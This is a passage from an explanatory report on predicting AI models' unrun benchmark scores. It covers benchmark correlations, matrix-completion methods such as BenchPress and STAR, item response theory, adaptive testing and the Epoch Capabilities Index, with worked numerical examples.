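The typical error in predicting one benchmark score from the other is similar in both groups, at √1.9 ≈ 1.4 in the varied group and √1.5 ≈ 1.2 in the similar one. Guessing the group's average would give typical errors of 3.2 and 1.4, so knowing the other score more than halves the error in the varied group but barely reduces it in the similar one. High correlations across several years of models can therefore be real but of little use to someone comparing two of this month's releases.

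Real collections often contain very different models. The models in Burnell and colleagues' study had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the BenchPress matrix includes models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). But it warns that sparse benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

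### Correlations that rest on five models

Sparse data make this worse because two benchmarks may have very few models in common. Epoch AI required at least 5 shared models for each pair, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that pairs in their matrix often share only 5 to 12.

In an invented example with five models, an old one scores 10 on both of two benchmarks. Four recent ones score 76, 78, 82 and 84 on one benchmark and, in the same order, 82, 76, 84 and 78 on the other. The correlation is zero among the four recent models, but 0.99 when the old model is included. The high correlation comes from the gap between the old model and the recent ones, so it doesn't help predict which recent model will do better.

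Searching through many pairs also turns up high correlations by luck. The BenchPress matrix has 8,778 pairs of benchmarks. If all the benchmarks were unrelated, with normally distributed scores and five models in common for each pair, about five pairs would still have a correlation of 0.99 or more on average. Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.99, between two groups of knowledge questions, but theirs is much more trustworthy because it uses 591 models. Any table of correlations should give the number of shared models beside each one.

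### Practice for a type of test

Differences in training may explain some of what looks like a separate ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who relate the smaller factor to *task preparation*, or how much a model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. If two models are equally able, the one trained on exam-style maths problems will probably do better on a maths exam.

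*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found models often ranked quite differently on related benchmarks, and that giving every model the same training for a task before testing it brought the rankings closer together. The 2026 paper got a similar result with a method that needs no separate training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths word problems, before the adjustment, and much more alike afterwards. If the two benchmarks had required different abilities, a little training would probably not have had this effect.

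Practice may not explain all of the smaller factor, because coding and competition maths may well differ in other ways. But the role of practice makes the factor less stable than an ability would be. A developer can add practice problems between versions of a model, which would change the model's score without much effect on its results elsewhere. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score might mean only that the model was unfamiliar with the format, which someone with modest resources could fix.

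### What a dominant factor says about causes

A general factor summarises correlations, but different causes can produce the same correlations. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks and improving it improves everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers must improve each ability separately but work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham took the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths.

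Model size may also explain the dominant factor. In Kearns's data, the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor, and adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size, and that it disappeared once the statistical model of the scores included size. But converting the scores to logits, which uses no information about size, had already split the factor in nearly the same way. And if larger models are more able, a factor that tracks size may still measure ability.

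Release date raises the same difficulty. Zhu found that it accounted for about half of the variation in the largest factor, and that adjusting for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no real drop. Newer models also have better data and training methods, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing.

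Changing how a model is trained and measuring which scores change would give better evidence about causes. The existing studies can only compare models that developers trained differently, but they suggest that a model can be stronger in one ability and weaker in another. In the sample of Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that instruction training was associated with higher scores on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and lower scores on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though the second relationship was less reliable.

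The distinction matters most when a developer departs from what others have done. For example, a developer might remove hacking material from a model's training data while continuing to improve its maths. In the deep world, the model's hacking would improve anyway, and a forecast based on older models would be about right. In the contingent world, its hacking might not improve, and the forecast would be too high. If the developer instead added hacking exercises without improving the maths, the forecast would be too low.

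## Filling an empty cell by matrix completion

If a few patterns account for most of the variation in a score matrix, a forecaster can estimate them from the known scores and use them to fill the empty cells. Film services predict ratings in much the same way, using a matrix with viewers as rows and films as columns, in which most viewers have rated only a few films. BenchPress adapts one of these methods to benchmark scores.

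### The BenchPress algorithm

Zeng and Papailiopoulos fill the matrix in four steps:

1. Convert every percentage score to a logit, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inwards. Ratings with no fixed maximum stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average of its known scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark.
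3. Predict the standardised value of every cell from the formula below.
4. Undo the standardisation and convert logits back to percentages.

The formula in step 3 for model m on benchmark b is

x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄(m) − x̄) + (x̄(b) − x̄) + u(m)·v(b),

where x̄ is the average of all known values, x̄(m) is the model's average and x̄(b) is the benchmark's. The first three terms are a global level, an offset for the model and an offset for the benchmark. Standardising has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so in practice they reduce to the model's own average.

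The last term is the rank-2 correction, which lets a model do better on some benchmarks than its average suggests. Each model has two numbers, u(m), and each benchmark has two, v(b). The correction multiplies the two first numbers together, does the same with the two second numbers, and adds the products. For example, if u(m) is (0.5, −0.2) and v(b) is (0.6, 1.0), the correction is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which raises the prediction by a tenth of a standard deviation.

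To find these numbers, let r(m,b) be what remains of a known value after subtracting the first three terms. BenchPress chooses u and v to minimise

Σ (r(m,b) − u(m)·v(b))² + λ (Σ |u(m)|² + Σ |v(b)|²),

where the first sum covers only the known cells and λ is 0.1. The second part is a penalty on large numbers. Without it, a model with two known scores could match both exactly by taking extreme values of u, which would then produce wild predictions elsewhere.

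Solving for u and v together is hard because they multiply each other, but either is easy to find if the other is fixed. With v fixed, each model's numbers come from an ordinary penalised regression:

u(m) = (Σ v(b)v(b)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ r(m,b)v(b),

where the sums run over the benchmarks that model has scores on, and I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. BenchPress then fixes u, solves for v in the same way, and keeps alternating. This is called *alternating least squares*. The result can depend on the random numbers it starts from, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

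### A prediction by hand

Suppose models A and B have scores on two benchmarks and model X has a score on only the first. Logits are in brackets.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% (0.00) | 73% (0.99) |
| Model B | 88% (1.99) | 95% (2.94) |
| Model X | 73% (0.99) | not run |

In logits, X's score on the first benchmark is halfway between A's and B's. The halfway point on the second benchmark is (0.99 + 2.94)/2 ≈ 1.97, which converts back to 88%.

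BenchPress would give the same answer. The average logit on the first benchmark is about 1.00, so X's standardised value is almost exactly zero, and so is its model average. That leaves no residual for the correction to fit, so the prediction is the second benchmark's average, a logit of 1.97, or 88%.

Interpolating on the raw scores gives a slightly different answer. X is 23/38, or 61%, of the way from A to B on the first benchmark, and 61% of the way from 73 to 95 is about 86%. If X had scored 99% on the first benchmark, interpolating on the raw scores would predict an impossible 101% on the second, while interpolating on the logits would predict 99.6%.

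### How close the predictions come

To choose this method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared every combination of seven transforms and twelve prediction methods. The transforms included raw scores, logits, square roots and a model's rank within each benchmark. The methods ranged from simple averages to a small neural network. For each model, they hid half its known scores and predicted them from the other half and the other models' scores, then repeated this with different random splits.

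BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 or more for benchmark averages. Predictions based on logits and each benchmark's average typically missed by 15.6% of the true score. Also using the model's average, which amounts to BenchPress without its rank-2 correction, reduced the typical error to 11.8%, and the correction reduced it to 7.8%. The logits mattered less, since the typical error was 8.3% when the full method used raw scores instead.

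Several methods using simple regressions between pairs of benchmarks or models were about as accurate, but they left between 14% and 40% of the hidden cells blank because too few scores overlapped. Comparing errors directly slightly favors these methods, because BenchPress had to predict every cell, including those with the least evidence.

The method also worked on other collections:

| Matrix | BenchPress MedAE | Simple baseline |
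|---|---|---|
| Original, May 2026 | 4.63 | 10.04 (benchmark mean, in logits) |
| Updated, August 2026 | 4.43 | – |
| HELM | 2.87 | 4.12 (benchmark median) |
| Every Eval Ever | 2.89 | 7.00 (benchmark median) |

HELM's scores were easier to guess in the first place, so BenchPress's lower error there doesn't mean that it is more useful on HELM. It removed only 30% of the baseline's error on HELM, compared with 54% on the original matrix and 59% on Every Eval Ever.

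Many users care more about which of two models is better than about exact scores. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of all pairs. These pairs include old models matched with new ones, which are often easy to tell apart. Picking out the strongest models was harder, and on a typical benchmark the predicted top tenth of models contained 72.4% of the true top tenth.

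Half of the predictions missed by more than 4.6 points, and the median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose it partly because a few large misses would have dominated an average. Accuracy varied about 40-fold across models.

### What makes a score predictable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed parts of the matrix to see which parts the predictions depended on. Errors rose when they removed benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target. Removing all the other benchmarks in the target's category made no detectable difference. A forecaster may therefore not need other hacking tests to predict a hacking score, as long as some benchmark in the matrix correlates strongly with it. Models were easier to predict when they had more known scores of their own and when the matrix contained another model with a similar profile.

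Most benchmarks have a close match of this kind. The researchers could identify the most strongly correlated benchmark for 132 of the 133, and the median of these correlations was 0.97, though many are based on very few models scored on both benchmarks. The lowest was 0.62, between the matrix's only safety benchmark and HumanEval, a coding test. One benchmark is weak evidence about safety behaviour in general, but this low correlation is a reason not to assume that the 4.6-point figure applies there.

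### Letting a language model guess

A forecaster could also ask a language model to predict the missing score. In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of five similar models, including those models' results on the target benchmark. GPT-5.5's MedAE was 3.50 points when the model and benchmark names were visible, better than BenchPress's 4.63, but it rose to 4.70 when the names were hidden.

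The difference between 3.50 and 4.70 comes from GPT-5.5's background knowledge about the names. Some of this knowledge, such as that one developer's models tend to be good at coding, would help with a real prediction. But the hidden scores came from public sources, so they may also have been in its training data. An evaluation that was never run has no score to recall, so 3.50 is probably too optimistic for that case. The test with hidden names is a fairer comparison, and there GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress but cost much more per prediction.

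### Predictions that carry their own uncertainty

*Probabilistic matrix factorisation* gives a range of plausible scores for each cell, whereas BenchPress's formula gives a single number. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models that process both images and text. The researchers evaluated 108 of these models on 176 datasets, so they had a complete matrix in which they could hide scores.

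The method assumes that each score is u(m)·v(b) plus random noise, and that the numbers in u and v come from normal distributions centred on zero. Many values of u and v fit the known scores reasonably well. A sampling procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws values in proportion to how plausible they are, and each draw gives a prediction for every empty cell. If the predictions from 100 draws range from 58 to 62 for one cell and from 30 to 80 for another, the second evaluation is more worth running because its score is less certain.

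When Zhao and colleagues revealed the most uncertain scores first, the remaining predictions improved faster than when they revealed scores at random. However, the draws reflect only the uncertainty within the assumed statistical model. If an AI model has an unusual ability that none of its known scores depend on, all the draws may be close to the same wrong score, so turning these ranges into dependable prediction intervals takes further work.

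The study's predictions became less accurate as more scores were hidden. For datasets scored by accuracy, the root-mean-square error (RMSE, which gives large misses extra weight) rose from about 7 points with 20% of the matrix hidden to about 16 with 90% hidden. With more than 90% hidden, the method could do worse than simple averages.

### Adding written information about models

When a new model has only one or two scores, information from outside the matrix becomes more valuable. Zhao and colleagues added profiles of each model, such as its size, its family and the component it uses to process images. The adjusted formulas are

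u′(m) = u(m) + h(m)Y and v′(b) = v(b) + g(b)X,

where h(m) and g(b) describe the model and the dataset, and Y and X are learned from the known scores. Two models from the same family thus start from similar predictions, even if one of them has hardly any scores. Model profiles helped considerably when data were sparse, but dataset profiles made little difference.

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces these hand-made profiles with text from technical reports, model pages and the web. It first makes a statistical prediction using numerical summaries of the text. GPT-5.1 then reads the documents, compares the model with others in its family and with models with similar scores, and proposes an adjustment Δ with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The final prediction is the statistical one plus cΔ.

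In one example, the statistical method predicted that InternVL3-78B would score 95.65 on an image-understanding benchmark. GPT-5.1's output cited scores between 86.8 and 88.2 for similar models, and the system lowered its prediction to 88.65, within 0.15 points of the true score.

Wang and colleagues tested STAR on 91 models released from January 2025 onwards, which had an average of only 1.4 known scores each. The mean absolute error was 8.18 points for ordinary probabilistic factorisation, 6.47 with the text summaries and 5.69 with GPT-5.1's adjustments. A language model working from descriptions alone did far worse, at 16.55. The researchers collected documents from within eight days of each model's release and removed benchmark scores from them. GPT-5.1's training data also ended before these models appeared, so memory is less likely to explain the improvement than in the GPT-5.5 test.

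STAR's advantage over ordinary factorisation shrank as more scores became available. The documents describe what developers chose to publish, which may be enough to estimate a model's general ability. It is much less clear whether they would reveal an undisclosed change in its hacking skill or honesty, and STAR's benchmarks did not test either.

### Comparing answers as well as scores

A score leaves out most of what a model wrote, so the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), a method from Helm and colleagues, uses the written answers. Earlier methods of this kind compared two models only on questions both had answered. PKPS also compares their answers to similar questions, which helps when the models have taken different tests.

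PKPS first converts every question and answer into a list of numbers representing its content, so that similar texts have similar lists. The affinity between models i and j is then

A(i,j) = Σ k(q,q′) s(a,a′) / Σ k(q,q′),

where the sums run over every pairing of a question q answered by model i with a question q′ answered by model j. Here k is the similarity of the questions and s is the similarity of the answers, a and a′. A pair of nearly identical questions counts heavily, while a question about algebra paired with one about contract law counts for little.

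The affinities determine the distance between each pair of models, and a standard technique turns these distances into a map on which similar models are close together. PKPS predicts a model's missing score on a benchmark from how other models' scores on that benchmark vary across the map.

Helm and colleagues compared it with ordinary low-rank completion by hiding results from HELM and Every Eval Ever. Errors are in points:

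| Mean absolute error | Low-rank completion | PKPS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 93 models | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM, 10 models | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 45 models | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever, 10 models | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The largest improvement from combining the methods was 28%, on Every Eval Ever with 45 models. On HELM with all 93 models, the scores alone were nearly as informative as the answers. Many of the tasks were closely related, including seven mathematics subjects in HELM, so the results don't show how well PKPS would transfer from mathematics to hacking.

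Helm and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the positions on the map become more accurate as models answer more questions, even if no two models share a question. But the bound on the error grows with 1/κ², where κ is the average similarity between questions given to different models. If κ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the bound becomes 25 times larger.

Answers could be particularly useful for safety tests, because a model that refuses a hacking task and one that tries and fails both score zero but give very different answers. However, someone must have stored the answers and be willing to share them, which is less likely for dangerous material.

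### Training a network to fill in tables

The methods above all learn patterns from the benchmark scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a neural network with about 78 million parameters that learned to complete tables in general from more than a million artificial tables with some cells hidden. Without further training, it can fill in a new table. It passes information along the rows and columns eight times, then outputs a probability distribution for each missing cell.

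Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer on four collections of benchmark scores. They held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed those models' available scores on 15 selected benchmarks and predicted the rest. On an early BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, MatrixFormer's RMSE was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for a regression method based on correlations between benchmarks. The regression was barely better than predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer also beat the regression on another sparse collection, but did about as well on a denser one and slightly worse on a complete table of scores for the 57 subjects in MMLU.

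A network trained on many kinds of table therefore seems most useful when a particular table has too few scores to reveal its own patterns. Saha and colleagues did not compare this network with the BenchPress predictor, so there is no direct evidence about which is more accurate.

Some of MatrixFormer's training tables had gaps that depended on the hidden values, as happens when developers withhold poor results. In principle, the network could learn to allow for this. The benchmark tests could not show whether it does, because researchers can only check predictions against published scores.

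### What mathematics can guarantee

Under strict conditions, completion is exact. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, showed that a standard calculation recovers most n × n matrices of rank r, with very high probability, if the number of known cells is at least

C n^1.2 r log n,

provided the rank isn't too large. C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the matrix. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank two, the formula gives about 2,300 × C known cells out of 10,000. If C is 1, a quarter of the cells is enough, but if C is 5, the formula asks for more cells than the matrix has. The theorem explains why completion becomes easier in large tables, but it doesn't certify any prediction in a matrix the size of BenchPress's. It also assumes that the known cells are a random sample and that the scores contain no noise.

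In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues give a guarantee designed for benchmarks. Their latent capability model treats each score as the product of an AI model's abilities and a task's requirements, plus noise. They prove that if there are r separate abilities, results on fewer than r tasks cannot give a useful guarantee about an unseen task.

Suppose a task depends only on reasoning, and two models both score 70 on it. One may be excellent at using hacking tools and the other very poor, so no calculation from that score alone can give a useful range of predicted scores for a task that depends on those tools.

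With enough tasks, the guaranteed range narrows as noise decreases and as the tasks differ more in what they require. Five tests of nearly the same ability provide little more information than one. In a matrix of 157 models and 86 tasks, Karuturi and colleagues found an effective rank of eight, so by their result a guarantee would need at least eight tasks. BenchPress can still make good predictions from fewer, because accuracy in typical cases requires much less than a guarantee does.

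All of this assumes that the unseen task draws on the same abilities as the others. The guarantee would therefore not apply to a dangerous capability that no existing benchmark measures.

### Benchmarks that no model has taken

Every method that relies only on the matrix fails when a column is completely empty. If nobody had run the hacking test on the three models in the opening section's first table, their maths scores (20, 40 and 30) and coding scores (30, 60 and 45) would not be enough to determine their hacking scores. If the table has rank one, the hacking scores must be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1.5, but they could be 4, 8 and 6 or 40, 80 and 60. If it has rank two, any three numbers fit, including ones that put the weakest model first.

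*Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) calls completion "clearly impossible" when a row or column has no known entries, and adds that a column unrelated to the others would have to be almost completely known to be recovered. More data on existing benchmarks doesn't help with either problem. BenchPress cannot standardise an empty column because there are no scores to average, and PKPS has no scores to relate to its map of models.

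New tests of dangerous capabilities are especially likely to have this problem. A popular coding benchmark soon has scores for dozens of models, but a private test of weapons knowledge may start with none and have very few for a long time.

Information about the benchmark can partly make up for missing scores. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies whether a language model can predict a target model's score on a new dataset from a written description of the dataset and how it will be marked, without running the target model. For instance, a description could show that a test is multiple-choice or that it resembles an older test with known results.

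Wang and colleagues tested this situation by hiding every score on benchmarks of mathematics, of reading text in images or of Chinese. They measured error as the average of the mean absolute error and the RMSE:

| Method | All scores hidden for some models | All scores hidden for some benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic factorisation | 11.6 | 44.0 |
| With text summaries | 9.8 | 42.6 |
| STAR, with GPT-5.1's adjustments | 8.8 | 16.6 |

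Predictions were much worse when a benchmark had no scores (an empty column) than when a model had none (an empty row). Other models' results show how hard each benchmark is, which gives a sensible first guess for a new model, but even the rough difficulty of a benchmark with no scores is unknown. Text summaries barely helped, perhaps because 28 benchmarks are too few to learn how a description relates to difficulty.

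GPT-5.1's adjustments made a large difference, but this result needs more caution than the one for new models. Some of the hidden scores may have been public before GPT-5.1's training data ended, so it could have memorized them. It could not have memorized scores on a new test. Even with this possible help, the error was about twice as large as for new models.

Running the new benchmark on a few models is a more reliable way to start. In a rank-one table without noise, a single score would determine the whole column. With noise and a second pattern, the forecaster needs several scores, preferably from models of very different ability. Zhao and colleagues added new datasets to their matrix and revealed a fifth of the existing models' scores on them. Factorisation then had an RMSE of 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for a prediction based on averages. Both errors were small partly because the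 new datasets were so hard that most models did badly, which made the scores easy to guess but less informative about which models were better.

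## Estimating ability from individual test items

A benchmark score combines hundreds or thousands of separate answers, and two models with the same score may have passed different items. *Item response theory* (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, uses those answers to place test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. An analyst can then predict how a model would do on items it has never attempted.

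### The two-parameter formula

A widely used version of IRT gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the inverse of the logit. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the chance is σ(−1.5), or 18%, for a model with θ = 0 and σ(1.5), or 82%, for a model with θ = 2.

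The formula needs a small change for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random will answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. The three-parameter version is c + (1 − c)P, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. With c = 0.25, the 18% becomes 39%.

If the analyst knows a and b for every item, a new model's ability is the θ that makes its passes and failures most probable. Take two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A model that passes only the first gets an ability of 0.86, and a model that passes only the second gets −0.86, although both scored 50%. Giving less weight to items with low a is useful because they are often faulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them had the wrong answer marked as correct. To predict the score on a whole benchmark, the analyst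 averages P over all its items, including those the model hasn't answered.

### Fitting abilities and items together

The analyst starts with only a table of passes and failures and must estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from it. One approach is to alternate between fitting the items and fitting the abilities, much as BenchPress does. The two methods are similar because the logit of P is aθ − ab, which is the item's a times the model's θ, plus an offset for the item, −ab. IRT therefore resembles matrix completion with a single pattern, except that the cells hold passes and failures instead of scores.

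The unit of ability is arbitrary, as it is for other latent factors. The zero is also arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any predictions. Analysts fix both by convention.

A more serious problem is that benchmark data have many questions but few test-takers. A school exam may have 50 questions and 100,000 pupils, but MMLU has 14,042 questions and a study of it may have a hundred models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the precision of the item estimates depends mainly on the number of test-takers, so adding questions doesn't help much. If a tenth of models pass an item, the logit of its pass rate, a rough guide to its difficulty, has a standard error of 0.47 with 50 models and 0.11 with 1,000.

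*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) found that with 50 models, ordinary IRT gave unusable estimates even for 100 selected maths questions. If nearly every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty grows towards infinity. Its estimated discrimination does the same if every model above a certain ability passes and every model below fails. Analysts usually prevent this with *priors*, assumptions about plausible values that make extreme estimates less extreme. But items that no model has passed then all get about the same high difficulty, although some may be far harder than others. The paper instead got usable estimates by adding the length of each model's written reasoning to the data.

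Joint maximum likelihood looks for the abilities and item parameters that together best fit the table. It also gives biased item estimates on a short test, however many models take it, because each new model adds another unknown ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids the method for this reason. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), with 4,272 models and 13,232 items, builds on methods that estimate abilities and item parameters together, which is reasonable when each model has answered thousands of items.

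Estimates of item difficulty are stable when there are enough models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* split 1,000 models into random halves and fitted each half separately, and the two sets of item difficulties had a correlation of 0.99. However, the 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of model family and size, so the halves were very similar. The difficulties might not hold as well for a new type of model.

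### Information and adaptive testing

An item is most useful when its outcome is uncertain. Its *Fisher information*,

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

measures how much it would narrow down the ability of a model at θ. For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, this is 0.56 at θ = 1 but only 0.024 at θ = −2, where the model will almost certainly fail. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty such items would give a model at θ = 1 a standard error of 0.30. A model at θ = −2 would need about 460 of them for the same precision.

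*Adaptive testing* uses this to choose items during the test. The program gives the model the most informative item at the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats. The next item is generally harder after a pass and easier after a failure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this procedure to safety benchmarks.

The test can stop once the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on successive versions of one model saved during its training, using HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The earliest versions needed about 20 items and those from midway through training needed more than 80, so any fixed number would have been too many for some versions or too few for others.

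### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the whole test measures one ability. It also assumes *local independence*, which means that among models of equal ability, those that pass one item are no more likely than the rest to pass another.

Five questions about the same passage probably violate local independence. If a model has an independent 50% chance on each, it will pass all five about 3% of the time. If all five answers depend on whether it understood the passage, it will pass all five half the time. The fit would then count one piece of evidence as five, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A hacking test in which each step requires the one before has the same problem.

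When test items measure more than one ability, fitting them to a single scale can hide what a safety researcher is looking for. Hofmann and colleagues at first fitted a single scale to six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The open model Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA as training continued, but its estimated ability on the single scale rose because the fit emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Hofmann and colleagues then went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

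*Multidimensional* IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d sets the difficulty. Suppose a hacking item has a₁ = 1 for reasoning, a₂ = 1.5 for tool use and d = 1. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 has a 73% chance of passing, and so does one with abilities of 0.5 and 1. Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, which may be unrealistic if the task can't be done at all without tools. Each extra ability also adds a parameter for every item, and item parameters are already hard to estimate. When Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities within each benchmark, the fit didn't consistently improve.

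### Putting different tests on one scale

IRT can compare models that have no items in common, as long as results from other models link the two sets of items. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because the answers to individual items are often unavailable. In their formula, introduced earlier, a model's capability C replaces θ, a benchmark's difficulty D replaces b, and its slope α replaces a. The formula gives the model's expected score on the benchmark instead of its chance of passing a single item.

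If two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, a model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of 1, since σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. Its expected score on the harder one is σ(1 − 2), or 27%. The difference in difficulty is estimated from models evaluated on both benchmarks. For example, a model that scores 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one has logits of about 2 and 0, which implies a difference of about 2.

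Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. Ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time, gave an RMSE of about 10 points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 predicted the hidden scores equally well, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

They also compared capability with a measurement not used in the fit, the *time horizon* estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This supports combining benchmarks, but the check used only about ten models that had been left out of the fit.

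### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A benchmark's slope measures how well it separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

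The fit uses only the scores that exist, so it can be calculated when some are missing. But a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range, because scores near the floor or ceiling are compatible with a wide range of capabilities. In a toy example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, the uncertainty in a model's ECI is 0.75 points for one score but 4 points for a score of 95%, where the benchmark is nearly saturated.

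Missing scores can still bias the index if their values affect whether they are missing. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to limit the effect by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

Epoch AI measures uncertainty with a Bayesian fit, which produces many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes consistent with the scores. It reports each model's average capability and the range containing the middle 90% of values. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and allows less noise near scores of 0 and 100.

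These ranges describe capability, so a forecaster has to convert them into scores. Suppose a model has an ECI of 150, with a range of 147 to 153. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is 72%, with a range of 58% to 83%. The prediction interval is wider than this range because ARC-AGI scores are noisy.

For its index, Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across its reasoning-effort settings, which is a debatable choice. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead treats each setting as a separate test-taker, which is better for predicting what a particular setting would score.

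A single capability score also can't represent a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by keeping the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimating capability from scores in one domain, such as mathematics. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

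The general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted the scale again. However, Epoch AI adjusts its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They can therefore show whether a model is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, but not whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability.

### Running fewer items

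If a few items are enough to estimate a model's ability, evaluators have little need to run the rest. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks reduced several benchmarks to 100 items each and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the full scores. A year later, metabench took a similar approach with an average of 143 items per benchmark. Both gave every model the same items.

Fluid Benchmarking, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, chooses them adaptively. The researchers fitted the items of six benchmarks using 102 models from a public leaderboard, then tested the method on successive versions of six other models saved during training. One of their measures resembles the prediction of an unrun test. They used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. The table gives the average error in rank:

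| Items run | Random items, plain average | Random items, IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The plain average over all items had an error of 9.1, so 50 well-chosen items did slightly better than the entire benchmark. Most of the improvement came from IRT, and choosing items adaptively mattered mainly when there were few of them. With its own 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had an error of 9.8. The error for metabench was 8.7, almost the same as Fluid Benchmarking's 8.6 with the same number of items.

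Choosing items adaptively made a bigger difference to stability. Madaan and colleagues (2024) had criticised IRT methods because their estimates fluctuated between successive versions of a model. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for tinyBenchmarks, which was less stable than a plain average of 100 random items. Adaptive testing with 100 items fluctuated less than a third as much as the plain average.

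### A comparison of eleven methods

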